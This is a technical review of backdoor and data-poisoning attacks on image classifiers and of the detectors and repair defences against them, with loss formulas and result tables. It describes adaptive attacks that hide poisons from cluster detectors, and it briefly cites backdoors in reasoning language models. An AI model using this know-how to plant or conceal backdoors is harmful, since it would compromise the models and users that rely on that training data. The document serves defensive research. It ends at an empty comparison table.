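The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists widening the gaps between classes as one of the recent proposals for protecting pre-trained networks from clean-label poisons.

Evidence on which images are easiest to poison gives this idea some indirect support. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make a model misclassify 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10 as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but it varied widely. In 59% of cases the attack worked in every trial, and in 17% it worked less than 40% of the time.

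Images that clean networks classified correctly throughout training were the hardest to poison. For some classes, the success rate was 47% on these images, compared with 94% on images whose predicted class kept changing. Similarly, Shafahi and colleagues had succeeded on 70% of the aeroplanes that the network was least sure of and 53% of random ones. A loss that left fewer images near a boundary might therefore leave fewer easy targets. But both results compare images under ordinary training, not networks trained with different losses.

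Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use a similarity loss to find poisons instead of to train the final classifier. They train a separate network on CIFAR-100 by comparing each image with a reference set $R$ that contains two images of every class. For an image $i$ of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\sum_{j \in R,\, y_j = y} e^{\tau\cos(z_i, z_j)}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{\tau\cos(z_i, z_j)}}$$

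where $z$ is the feature and τ is a learned scale. The loss is low when the image is much more similar to references of its own class than to the others. To clean a new dataset, the defender freezes this network and replaces the references with a few images that an expert has checked, by default 20 clean ones and two poisons. The filter drops an image if at least half of its similarity weight falls on the known poisons.

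The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, in which each colour value could differ from the original by up to 16 levels. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% means one successful trial.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, deep k-NN | Poisons found, deep k-NN | Success, SAGE | Poisons found, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 25% | 10% | 85 | 0% | 497 |
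| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 0% | 176 | 0% | 496 |
| Gradient matching | 95% | 10% | 39 | 5% | 480 |

Deep k-NN found far fewer poisons here than in the tests by Peri and colleagues, who counted only sets of poisons that had already succeeded. Many of the poisons it missed may never have reached the target's class in feature space, which would make them harder to spot and less harmful. That would explain how the filter stopped every bullseye attack while finding only about a third of the poisons.

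SAGE found nearly all of these poisons, but it needed two confirmed poisons to start from, which a defender may not have. On Tiny ImageNet it found only half of the bullseye poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the filter could try to make new poisons less similar to the confirmed ones or more similar to the clean references.

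## Finding backdoored training data by how its features separate

A backdoored network may classify a ship with a yellow square in the corner as an aeroplane, but the image's features usually differ from those of real aeroplanes. Many detectors use this difference to find poisons in the training data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that an attacker can make the difference much smaller just by choosing the poisons differently. Later defences try to make it visible again.

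### Why triggered images form a cluster

If the training data contain ships with the yellow square and the label "aeroplane", the network learns to recognise those ships by the square and the real aeroplanes by their appearance. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected the features of the two groups to differ. They planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In all three, the features of the poisoned class fell into two clear clusters, while those of an unpoisoned class of reviews did not.

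The square predicts the label by itself, so training strengthens the network's response to it. This response must also outweigh everything in the picture that indicates a ship. Qi and colleagues add that learning the trigger is almost a separate task from learning to recognise aeroplanes, so little in training pushes the network to give poisoned images and clean aeroplane images similar features. They use the term "latent separability" for the assumption that poisoned and clean images have distinguishable features.

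### From features to flagged images

Chen and colleagues' detector, Activation Clustering, doesn't need any images known to be clean. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data in the usual way.
2. Run every training image through the network and record its feature.
3. Sort the features by class and examine each class separately.
4. Reduce the features to a few dimensions, because distances distinguish near from far points poorly when there are many dimensions.
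5. Split each class in two with k-means. This method places two centres, assigns each feature to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its features, and repeats.
6. Test whether either cluster consists of poisons.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes. Chen and colleagues suggest three tests. The simplest compares cluster sizes, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half and poisoned images usually form a small cluster. Another uses the silhouette score, which is high when features lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other. They recommend treating a class as suspicious when its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. The slowest test trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the images left out. This network should classify altered ships mostly as ships and real aeroplanes mostly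 as aeroplanes.

The size test fails if there are too many poisons. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) gives their share of the target class as $p/(q+p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of the dataset that is poisoned and $q$ is the original size of the class as a fraction of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, $q$ is 0.1. If 0.3% of the dataset is poisoned, poisons make up about 3% of the target class. At 10%, they make up half of it and are no longer the smaller group.

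### How wide the gap must be

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers instead of clusters. For each class, they find the direction $v$ along which the features vary most and give each image the score

$$\big((f_i - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the average feature of the class. They remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons they expect, and retrain the network.

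This works if the poisons are what makes the features vary most. Let ε be the share of poisons in the class and Δ the distance between the average poison and the average clean image. Mixing the two groups adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ along the line between their averages. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate almost all the poisons when

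$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Δ must be about 11 times σ with 250 poisons among 5,000 clean images, and about 14 times σ with 150. Fewer poisons are harder to find, though a smaller gap may be enough in practice.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned training images were enough to make the network misclassify about 90% of triggered test images. Filtering and retraining brought the error rate on these images to within one percentage point of a clean network's. The method failed on raw pixels because the trigger's effect there is too small compared with the ordinary variation between images.

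### An attack that narrows the gap

Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a few training images but does not control the training. Their attack leaves the correct labels on some triggered images, so the network cannot learn that the trigger alone means "aeroplane". It has to combine the trigger with other parts of the picture, which makes the features of poisons more like those of ordinary images. The attacker also varies the trigger between training images, which spreads the poisons out in feature space. These triggers are weakened, but using a stronger one at test time restores much of the attack's success.

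They tested this with a trigger blended into the whole image (Adap-Blend) and with small patches (Adap-Patch). Besides the two detectors above, they used SCAn, which tests whether a class contains one group or two, and SPECTRE, which uses robust statistics to estimate how clean features vary. The table shows the percentage of poisons each detector removed from CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 poisons, not counting correctly labelled images with a trigger.

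| Attack | Success without defence (%) | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.47 |
| Clean-label | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.26 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.09 |

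SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence that the new attacks work. It removed at least 96% of the poisons in all six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, but at most 6.9% in the new ones. After filtering and retraining, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%. Activation Clustering and SCAn also missed every poison in the ordinary blend attack, so their failure against Adap-Blend is weaker evidence that the new method works.

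Adap-Blend needed both changes to hide from SPECTRE, which removed 67.3% of its poisons when the attack had no correctly labelled triggered images, and 28.0% when it used the same full trigger in training and testing. Using only 50 poisons did not hide the ordinary blend attack, since SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of them.

Adding more correctly labelled images hides the poisons better but weakens the backdoor. With 450 such images instead of 150, Adap-Blend's success rate fell from 76.5% to 56.5%. The poisons also became much easier to detect when there were 1,000 of them. Some difference between the poisons and the clean images always remained, and Qi and colleagues could see it when they fitted a boundary knowing which images were poisons.

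An attacker can also directly optimise poisoned features to be similar to clean ones, but the similarity may not survive the defender's own training. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tested such an attack against a defence that learns poisoned and clean features in separate branches. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%. According to the paper, this is because the similarity is hard to preserve when the defender trains without the attacker's loss.

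### Smoothing labels by learning speed

Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, change the training so that existing detectors have a wider gap to work with. They start from label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the labelled class with a slightly lower one and spreads the rest over the other classes. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate α, the loss is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = L + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_k (z_y - z_k)$$

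where $L$ is ordinary cross-entropy and $z_y$ is the logit of the labelled class. The extra term penalises large leads, whereas a margin loss demands larger ones. Smoothing also makes each class more compact.

A single smoothing rate affects poisoned and clean images in the same way. With ten classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit leads the others by 3.7 if the smoothing rate α is 0.2, and by 6.2 if α is 0.02. Images with different rates therefore tend to end up in different parts of feature space. When Peng and colleagues gave the two halves of each class different rates, the class visibly split in two.

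The defender doesn't know which images are poisons, so LS2 sets each image's rate by how quickly the network learns it. During the first ten epochs (passes through the data), LS2 gives every image a rate of 0.1 and records how far the labelled class's score is above the highest score of any other class. It then averages these leads for each image and assigns rates between 0 and 0.2, with higher rates for larger average leads. Falsely labelled poisons usually had smaller leads than clean images, while the poisons of one clean-label attack had larger ones, and either difference can widen the gap between poisoned and clean features.

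The table shows the percentage of poisons removed from CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, a fixed smoothing rate of 0.1, and LS2:

| Detector | Adap-Blend: ordinary | Fixed | LS2 | Adap-Patch: ordinary | Fixed | LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 0.7 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 5.3 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| SCAn | 11.3 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 54.7 |
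| SPECTRE | 2.6 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 4.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |

With LS2 and SPECTRE, Adap-Blend's success rate fell from 71.9% to 2.4% and Adap-Patch's from 78.8% to 2.5%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.2 and 3.0 points, respectively. Activation Clustering hardly benefited, because splitting a class in two works poorly when only about 3% of it is poisoned.

Peng and colleagues also designed an attack against LS2. They used SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to images. Its poisons are fairly similar to clean images in learning speed. They then put only part of the pattern into each training image, as in Adap-Blend. With half the pattern, the attack succeeded 41.7% of the time without a defence, 17.2% with SPECTRE and 12.5% with SPECTRE and LS2. The combined defence still missed 40% of the poisons. The attack did not adjust individual poisons to match the learning speed of clean images, and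 one that did might succeed more often.

### Pulling together images that look alike

Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, use the correctly labelled triggered images against the attacker. Their loss pulls together the features of images that share small visual details, whatever their labels:

$$\sum_i L(x_i, y_i) + \beta\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,\|f(x_i) - f(x_j)\|$$

Here $s_{ij}$ measures how similar two images are. To compute it, LFPD finds the ten most distinct corners in each image and counts how many have a close match in the other. It sets $s_{ij}$ to zero unless the similarity is higher than any found between clean images of the two classes. Otherwise, the loss might pull clean images of cats and dogs together.

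A triggered ship labelled "aeroplane" and a triggered frog labelled "frog" share the trigger. Pulling their features together draws the ship away from the real aeroplanes. LFPD then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class in a small set of clean images, flags training images that are very unlikely under the distribution for their label, and trains the network to forget them.

On CIFAR-10, LFPD found every poison from Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and TaCT, an older attack that also includes correctly labelled triggered images. It wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean images. After unlearning, the attacks' success rates fell from 66–86% to 0.1–6.3%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points.

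The detection rates are probably somewhat optimistic because, for every method, Guo and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated poisoned images from clean ones. A defender could do this only by already knowing which images were poisoned. They also did not test an attack designed against LFPD, such as one whose trigger creates few matching corners.

### Looking for clusters early in training

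In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss but look for poisoned images during the first ten epochs. They argue that networks learn triggers early, so poisoned images already form a separate cluster while most clean images still lie together. Their method, Cluster Segregation Concealment, reduces the features to a few dimensions after each epoch and groups them with DBSCAN, which joins points in dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.

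The detector flags any cluster, other than the largest, that contains either a single class or all classes. This rule depends on when in training it is applied. If the network had already formed ten clusters, one per class, the detector would flag nine of them. A loss that makes classes compact and separate early in training could therefore make the detector useless.

After training, the method moves all flagged images into a new class, which would be the eleventh on CIFAR-10. It freezes the layers that compute the features and retrains only the last layer for ten epochs. During this retraining, the network learns to assign images containing the trigger to the new class instead of the one the attacker chose.

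The table compares the method with Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10. Precision is the percentage of flagged images that are poisoned, and recall is the percentage of poisoned images that are flagged.

| Attack | Activation Clustering, precision | Recall | CSC, precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 37.2 | 80.9 | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| SIG (clean-label) | 5.4 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 94.2 |
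| Adap-Blend | 61.3 | 81.2 | 98.2 | 84.6 |

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 96.55% to 0.02%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.66% to 94.37%. The success rate of Adap-Blend fell from 90.29% to 0.0%, even though the method missed about 15% of the attack's poisoned samples.

The version of Adap-Blend in this test was probably easier to detect than the original. Activation Clustering found 81.2% of its poisoned samples, but none in the tests by Qi and by Peng. This version might have used more poisoned samples, since Shi and colleagues poisoned 1% to 10% of the dataset when testing other attacks, while Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3%. Shi and colleagues did not test an attack designed to avoid clustering in the first epochs.

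### Whether compact classes hide poisons

The center loss pulls every image labelled "aeroplane" towards the same point, including ships that carry the trigger and have that label. If the pull is strong, it could remove the gap between poisoned and clean features that detectors rely on. The condition for Spectral Signatures depends only on the ratio of this gap, Δ, to the spread, σ, so compactness hides poisons only if it shrinks the gap more than the spread. Pulling every feature towards its centre by the same fraction shrinks both equally, which makes the condition no harder to meet.

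Shrinking the distances between features may not be enough to hide a backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) planted backdoors in a different kind of model, language models that reason in vectors instead of words. A simple classifier still perfectly distinguished triggered from clean inputs even when a penalty shrank feature distances 16-fold. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have no labelled examples to train such a classifier on.

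Label smoothing is a closer test because it makes classes more compact without treating poisons differently. In the LS2 comparison, smoothing at a fixed rate greatly helped SPECTRE find Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch poisons. But when SIG poisons contained seven eighths of the wave pattern, SPECTRE removed 92.7% of them without smoothing, 2.0% with the same fixed rate, and 94.0% with LS2.

One possible reason is that SIG's poisoned images show the class on their label. Training can bring them close to the other images in that class by suppressing the response to the pattern, whereas a ship labelled "aeroplane" also has to lose its resemblance to ships. This can't be the whole explanation, because smoothing also weakened SPECTRE against one attack with false labels, whose success rate after filtering rose from 5.1% to 40.2%.

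Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives a theoretical reason to expect poisons to be hidden. Under neural collapse, all training images with one label approach the same average feature, even if some of the labels are false. Granziol analyses the effect with kernel regression, which predicts an output from an input's similarity to the training examples and is an exact model of some very wide networks. If the poisons all lie at nearly the same point, they can change the output for a triggered test image by $\Delta f$ while adding a curvature of only

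$$\frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2$$

to the loss around that image. Here $r$ is the distance between the test image and the poisons, and ℓ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. As $r$ approaches zero, the backdoor keeps working but the curvature disappears.

This proves that a defender who looks for the backdoor in the curvature of the loss can miss it. The proof does not cover a defender who looks for clusters, because $r$ is the distance from the poisons to a triggered test image, not to clean images of the target class. The poisons and triggered test images could be nearly identical and still lie far from clean images of aeroplanes.

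Granziol measured that distance more directly on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and aeroplane as the target class. The average feature of clean ships was 5.2 units from that of clean aeroplanes, but adding the trigger reduced this to 1.6. Across all nine non-target classes, the distance with the trigger was between 1.1 and 1.8. Individual clean aeroplanes were typically about 2.2 from their average, so the poisons had moved well into the region of the target class.

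They could still be distinguished from it, however. Triggered images from every class clustered more tightly than clean images of the same class. When Granziol added the trigger to real aeroplanes, the average of their features also moved, by 1.9. The figure of 2.2 also combines variation in all directions. Clean aeroplanes may vary much less along the direction in which the trigger moves features, which could leave a gap wide enough for a detector such as SPECTRE to find.

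## Training and repairing models against backdoors with separation losses

Some defenders have a poisoned dataset and want to train a clean model on it. Others have downloaded a finished model with a backdoor and want to repair it, usually with a few clean images and much less computation than training. In both cases, the trigger causes misclassification by moving an image's features. For example, adding a yellow square to an image of a ship moves its features to a region where the last layer outputs "aeroplane". A defence works if the square no longer has this effect and the network still classifies ordinary images well.

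### The supervised contrastive loss

The triplet loss compares an image with one positive and one negative. The supervised contrastive loss, which MOREL uses as its separation term, compares it with every other image in the batch, treating those with the same label as positives and the rest as negatives. If $z_i$ is the feature of image $i$ scaled to length 1, and the batch holds a single positive $p$ and a single negative $n$, the loss reduces to

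$$L_i = \log\Big(1 + e^{(z_i\cdot z_n - z_i\cdot z_p)/\tau}\Big) = \log\Big(1 + e^{(D(i,p) - D(i,n))/2\tau}\Big)$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two features and τ is a fixed scale. Like the triplet loss, this depends only on how much closer the positive is than the negative, but it never reaches zero. If the similarities are 0.8 for the positive and 0.6 for the negative, the squared distances are 0.4 and 0.8, and a triplet loss with FaceNet's margin of 0.2 is zero. The contrastive loss is still 0.13 at τ = 0.1, so training keeps moving the features.

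In a CIFAR-10 batch of 128, each image has about 13 positives and 114 negatives, which form about 1,450 triplets. The loss uses all of these triplets at once.

On poisoned data, however, the loss can teach the model the backdoor. A ship with the yellow square and the label "aeroplane" counts as a positive for every real aeroplane, so training pulls its features towards theirs. Effective Backdoor Defense (2022) therefore drops the images whose features change most when cropped, rotated or recoloured, then trains on the rest with the supervised contrastive loss. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that this method detected every poisoned image with a fixed patch, but only 21% to 29% of those in the Adap-Blend attack, whose trigger survives such changes.

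### Backdoors in contrastive training

Another way to avoid false labels is to train the features without any labels. Self-supervised contrastive learning makes two altered versions of each image and treats them as a positive pair. All other images are negatives, even those of the same class. The defence DBD trains the features this way and uses the labels only afterwards. In tests by Guo and colleagues, DBD stopped attacks that rely on false labels, but a clean-label attack still succeeded more than 89% of the time.

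*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains how an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model trained without labels. The attacker adds a trigger only to images of the target class, for instance by strengthening one spatial frequency. Contrastive training then pulls together the features of two altered versions of each image. If the target class is aeroplanes, both versions of a poisoned image contain the trigger and parts of an aeroplane, so the model learns to link the trigger with aeroplanes. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 61.5% to 98.3% of the time, depending on the contrastive method.

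The link depends on the aeroplane remaining recognisable. With SimCLR, a common contrastive method, a square patch 5 pixels wide gave an attack success rate of 57.0%, but one 10 pixels wide gave only 0.1%. In supervised training, a stronger trigger generally makes the attack more successful, because the network can learn to rely on the trigger alone.

This difference weakens defences made for supervised models. One of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning, flags the images whose loss falls fastest early in training. When it flagged 1% of the data, it caught 92.8% of the poisons in supervised training but only 2.4% in contrastive training, where the model learned poisoned and clean images at a similar pace. When SCAn, one of the cluster detectors, wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it found 66.5% of the poisons in the supervised model and 28.0% in the contrastive one.

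Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to that class, and it flags a class whose patch is unusually small. For a patch trigger, the anomaly score was 4.57 in the supervised model but 1.09 in the contrastive one, below the usual threshold of 2. Repair methods that use Neural Cleanse to identify the target class may therefore miss it in a contrastive model.

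The poisons can still be detected because they form a much denser cluster than the clean images of the target class around them. Li and colleagues removed dense clusters with DBSCAN, which caught 96.6% of the poisons along with 10.2% of the clean images. After retraining, the attack success rate was 13.3%. A slower clustering method caught 99.6% of the poisons and no clean images. Li and colleagues expect the attack to work against the supervised contrastive loss too, but did not test this.

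### Moving triggered images back to their own class

Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*, repair a trained model with a contrastive loss. They assume that the defender has a clean 5% of the training data and knows the target class, for example from another detection method. The defender does not know the trigger, so they reconstruct it with the Neural Cleanse search.

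The method then keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model and trains a second copy, much as the triplet defence for language models does. For a clean ship $x$ and the same ship with the reconstructed trigger $\hat{x}$, it uses three features:

- The anchor $z$ is the feature of $\hat{x}$ in the trained copy.
- The positive $z^+$ is the feature of $x$ in the frozen copy, which is where the ship belongs.
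- The negative $z^-$ is the feature of $\hat{x}$ in the frozen copy, which is where the backdoor sends it.

The loss is the contrastive loss with one positive and one negative:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z,z^+)/\tau} + e^{\cos(z,z^-)/\tau}}$$

The two copies start out identical, so $z$ equals $z^-$ and their cosine is 1. If the cosine with the positive starts at 0.2, the loss at τ = 0.5 is 1.78. Raising that cosine to 0.9 and lowering the cosine with the negative to 0.2 reduces the loss to 0.22.

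On CIFAR-10, the method cut the success rate of three attacks with false labels from about 99% to between 2% and 3%, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Against the clean-label attack SIG, the success rate fell from 99.03% to 3.56%, but clean accuracy also fell from 84.64% to 73.81%. Yue and colleagues attribute this to poor reconstruction of the trigger. The search favours small patches, whereas SIG spreads a wave pattern over the whole image.

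The loss function may also contribute to the drop in accuracy. It has no term for ordinary images in the trained copy, so it doesn't directly keep their features in place. More clean data can hurt, because it adds negative pairs that push features away from their old positions. With 20% of the training data, clean accuracy fell, and Yue and colleagues added a final stage that uses only the positive pairs.

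Amula, Samavedam and colleagues later retested model-contrastive repair in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* and found much larger drops in clean accuracy. When they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-100 with a blended trigger, the repair removed the backdoor completely but cut clean accuracy from 69.0% to 28.0%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 33.8%. The researchers developed a rival defence and may not have tuned the older method for each dataset.

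### Penalising movement towards the target class

The rival method, Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense, needs no triggered images, real or reconstructed. Its basic version also assumes about 5% clean data and uses Neural Cleanse to find the target class $t$. It computes a centre for each class from the clean images, then estimates the direction in which the trigger shifts a class's features as the direction from that class's centre to the target's. Amula and colleagues found that, in the last layers of the network, this estimate agreed well with the actual shift caused by triggers.

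Fine-tuning uses ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on this direction. For a clean image of class $c$ with feature $f$, the penalty is in effect

$$\lambda\,\cos(f-\mu_c,\;\mu_t-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_t$ are the centres and λ is 10. (The published formula uses the gradient of the squared distance from $f$ to $\mu_c$, which points the same way as $f-\mu_c$.) Suppose the ship centre is at (0, 0) and the aeroplane centre at (10, 0). A ship at (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and one at (−3, 4) a cosine of −0.6, so training turns ships away from the aeroplane side. A ship at (0.3, 0.4) also has a cosine of 0.6. The penalty thus depends on the direction of a feature from its centre and not on its distance, and enlarging all the features cannot lower it.

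After repair, six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.3% to 6.8% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 9.4 points. The method did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where attacks succeeded 14% to 21% of the time and clean accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points.

Amula and colleagues also tested triggers that could occur naturally. In one experiment, a face recogniser identified anyone wearing sunglasses as the same person. The repair cut the attack's success rate from 86.2% to 5.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%. Model-contrastive repair left the success rate at 38.1% and clean accuracy at 33.3%.

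If the defender does not know the target class, a variant treats each class in turn as the target. It also worked against an attack that made the model label every class as the next one in the list, reducing the attack's success rate from 85.1% to 1.0%.

For an adaptive test, Amula and colleagues used an existing attack that makes poisoned features look like clean ones. They combined it with WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the image. Model-contrastive repair left the attack's success rate at 60.2%, while their method lowered it to 0.4%. But clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 74.6%, and the attack was not designed to change the direction in which the trigger moves features, which their method relies on.

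### Fine-tuning with a fixed simplex

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) found that backdoors disturb the symmetric arrangement that ordinary training produces. In CIFAR-100 networks, the lengths of the last layer's weight vectors had a standard deviation of 0.9% of their mean when the training data was clean and 5.3% when 5% of it was poisoned. The angles between the vectors hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the target class's vector was consistently shorter than the others.

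Their repair requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target class. It replaces the last layer's weight vectors with the vertices of a randomly oriented simplex, freezes them, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean images. Each class's features then have to move to match a new direction.

The simplex method cut the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 2.9% with 5% clean data, and to 4.2% with 1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images cut it to 10.0% and 22.0% respectively, and its results varied widely between runs. The simplex method did less well when the trigger was a photo filter. Attacks with one such filter still succeeded 14.9% of the time on average, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 85.4%. In a vision transformer, a more sophisticated attack succeeded 10.8% of the time after repair, although four of the six other methods tested there left its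 success rate at 100%.

An attacker could prepare for this repair by training the backdoored model with a simplex in the last layer from the start. When Gu and colleagues tried this, the attack had a success rate of 90.65% before repair. Fine-tuning with 5% clean data lowered the success rate to 2.56% and raised clean accuracy from 87.68% to 91.48%. Fine-tuning with 1% clean data instead lowered the success rate to 4.61%.

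This test also shows that a simplex does not prevent a backdoor during training, since the attacker's network had perfectly spaced weight vectors and still learned the trigger. The repair probably works because the new simplex has a different orientation. Fine-tuning on clean images trains the network to map ordinary aeroplanes to the new aeroplane direction, but not to map triggered ships there. If so, a frozen layer of ordinary random weights might work nearly as well, but the main experiments don't include this comparison.

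### Training from a few clean images

Guo and colleagues' Prototype-Guided Robust Learning trains a clean model directly on poisoned data. The defender needs ten clean images per class but no knowledge of the trigger or target. The network trains on these images alone for five epochs, then on the full dataset with two safeguards.

The first safeguard checks the labels. Each class's centre is the average feature of its clean images, and each training image gets the provisional label of the class whose centre is closest in angle to the image's feature. The network trains only on images whose provisional label matches the supplied one. Early in training, most features may lie near a single centre, so the method also requires the provisional labels to be spread roughly evenly over the classes. Without this requirement, accuracy fell from 92% to 16% and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

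The second safeguard gives each image a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close its feature is to those of the clean images with the same label. The closest 90% of images get a weight of 1. A negative weight makes the network unlearn the image's label until the network no longer predicts that label.

Each safeguard covers attacks that the other misses. The table shows the percentage of poisons found on CIFAR-10 when 0.3% of the data was poisoned:

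| Attack | Label check alone | Weights alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 5 | 99 | 100 |
| Frequency pattern, clean-label | 0 | 97 | 93 |
| Adap-Blend | 95 | 7 | 86 |

Adap-Blend includes correctly labelled images with the trigger, which make its poisons hard to separate from clean images. But the correctly labelled images also make the network learn the backdoor more slowly, so it still recognises a triggered ship as a ship and the label check rejects the label "aeroplane". With a fixed patch, the network learns the false label too early for that check to work, but the poisons form a separate group that the weights reveal.

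With both safeguards, the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time at poisoning rates of 0.3% and 5%, and accuracy stayed above 91%. With only one clean image per class, a patch attack succeeded 1% of the time, though accuracy fell to 87%.

Guo and colleagues then designed an attack against both safeguards. It poisons only images of the target class, so their labels are correct. It trains a generator to make triggers that keep the poisoned images close to clean ones in feature space while moving images of other classes towards the target class. During this training, it repeatedly runs the whole defence and adjusts the generator to the resulting network.

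The attack succeeded 66% of the time, but the same trigger also worked 64% of the time on a network trained with this defence on clean data. Poisoning therefore added almost nothing, and the trigger mainly acted as an adversarial example. Cleaning the training data cannot stop such an attack, because the trigger exploits the network's ordinary sensitivity to small changes.

### Sending poisoned features down a decoy branch

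*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* presents a defense that needs no clean images and no knowledge of the trigger. Before training, the defender adds a small branch that runs from the input to the last layer, parallel to the main network. A trigger is usually much simpler than an object, so the small branch tends to learn it first. After training, the defender removes this branch.

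Left alone, the main network would eventually learn the backdoor too, so extra loss terms keep the branches apart. Let $f$ and $g$ be an image's features in the main and decoy branches, and $p$ and $q$ the two sets of class probabilities. Let $\mu_y$ and $\nu_y$ be the average main and decoy features of images labelled $y$ in the previous epoch. After the first epoch, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \cos(f,g) - \alpha\|p-q\| + \cos(f,\nu_y) + \cos(g,\mu_y) - \cos(g,\nu_y)$$

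The first cosine and the probability term make the branches respond differently to the same image. The next two cosines push each branch away from what the other learned earlier, and the last keeps the decoy consistent with what it learned earlier itself. These terms separate two representations of one image, whereas the losses for classifiers separate images of different classes.

The decoy may also learn some easy clean images, which the main network would then fail to learn. To prevent this, the cross-entropy term uses a weighted average of the two predictions and gives more weight to the less confident branch. If the decoy predicts a clean image's label with high confidence, the main network gets most of the weight and learns the image too.

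On CIFAR-10, the extra terms lowered the average success rate of five attacks from 90.8% to 0.5%. Training on entirely clean data with this method lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. But the decoy has to be the right size. The WaNet attack succeeded 1.3% of the time with a two-block decoy, compared with 81.7% for one block and 80.4% for three. A defender who does not know the attack cannot choose the size by measuring the attack's success, so the proposed rule is to use one block for each stage at which the main network halves the image's resolution. The rule also worked on a ResNet-18, where the average success rate of ten attacks fell from 94.5% to 0.4%.

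The paper tests three adaptive attacks. The first makes poisons slower to learn, and the second makes them hard for the decoy to learn. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time without the defence and at most 0.01% of the time with it. The third, the feature-matching attack mentioned earlier, was the strongest, succeeding 1.90% of the time against the defence. All three optimise the trigger on a substitute network that lacks the extra loss terms. An attacker who ran the whole defence while designing the trigger, as Guo and colleagues did with theirs, might do better.

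### Comparing the methods

All five methods have results for a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages before and after each defence. The last column shows the highest success rate of an adaptive attack when the defender had the listed amount of clean data.

| Method | Clean data | Trigger and target | Data poisoned | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
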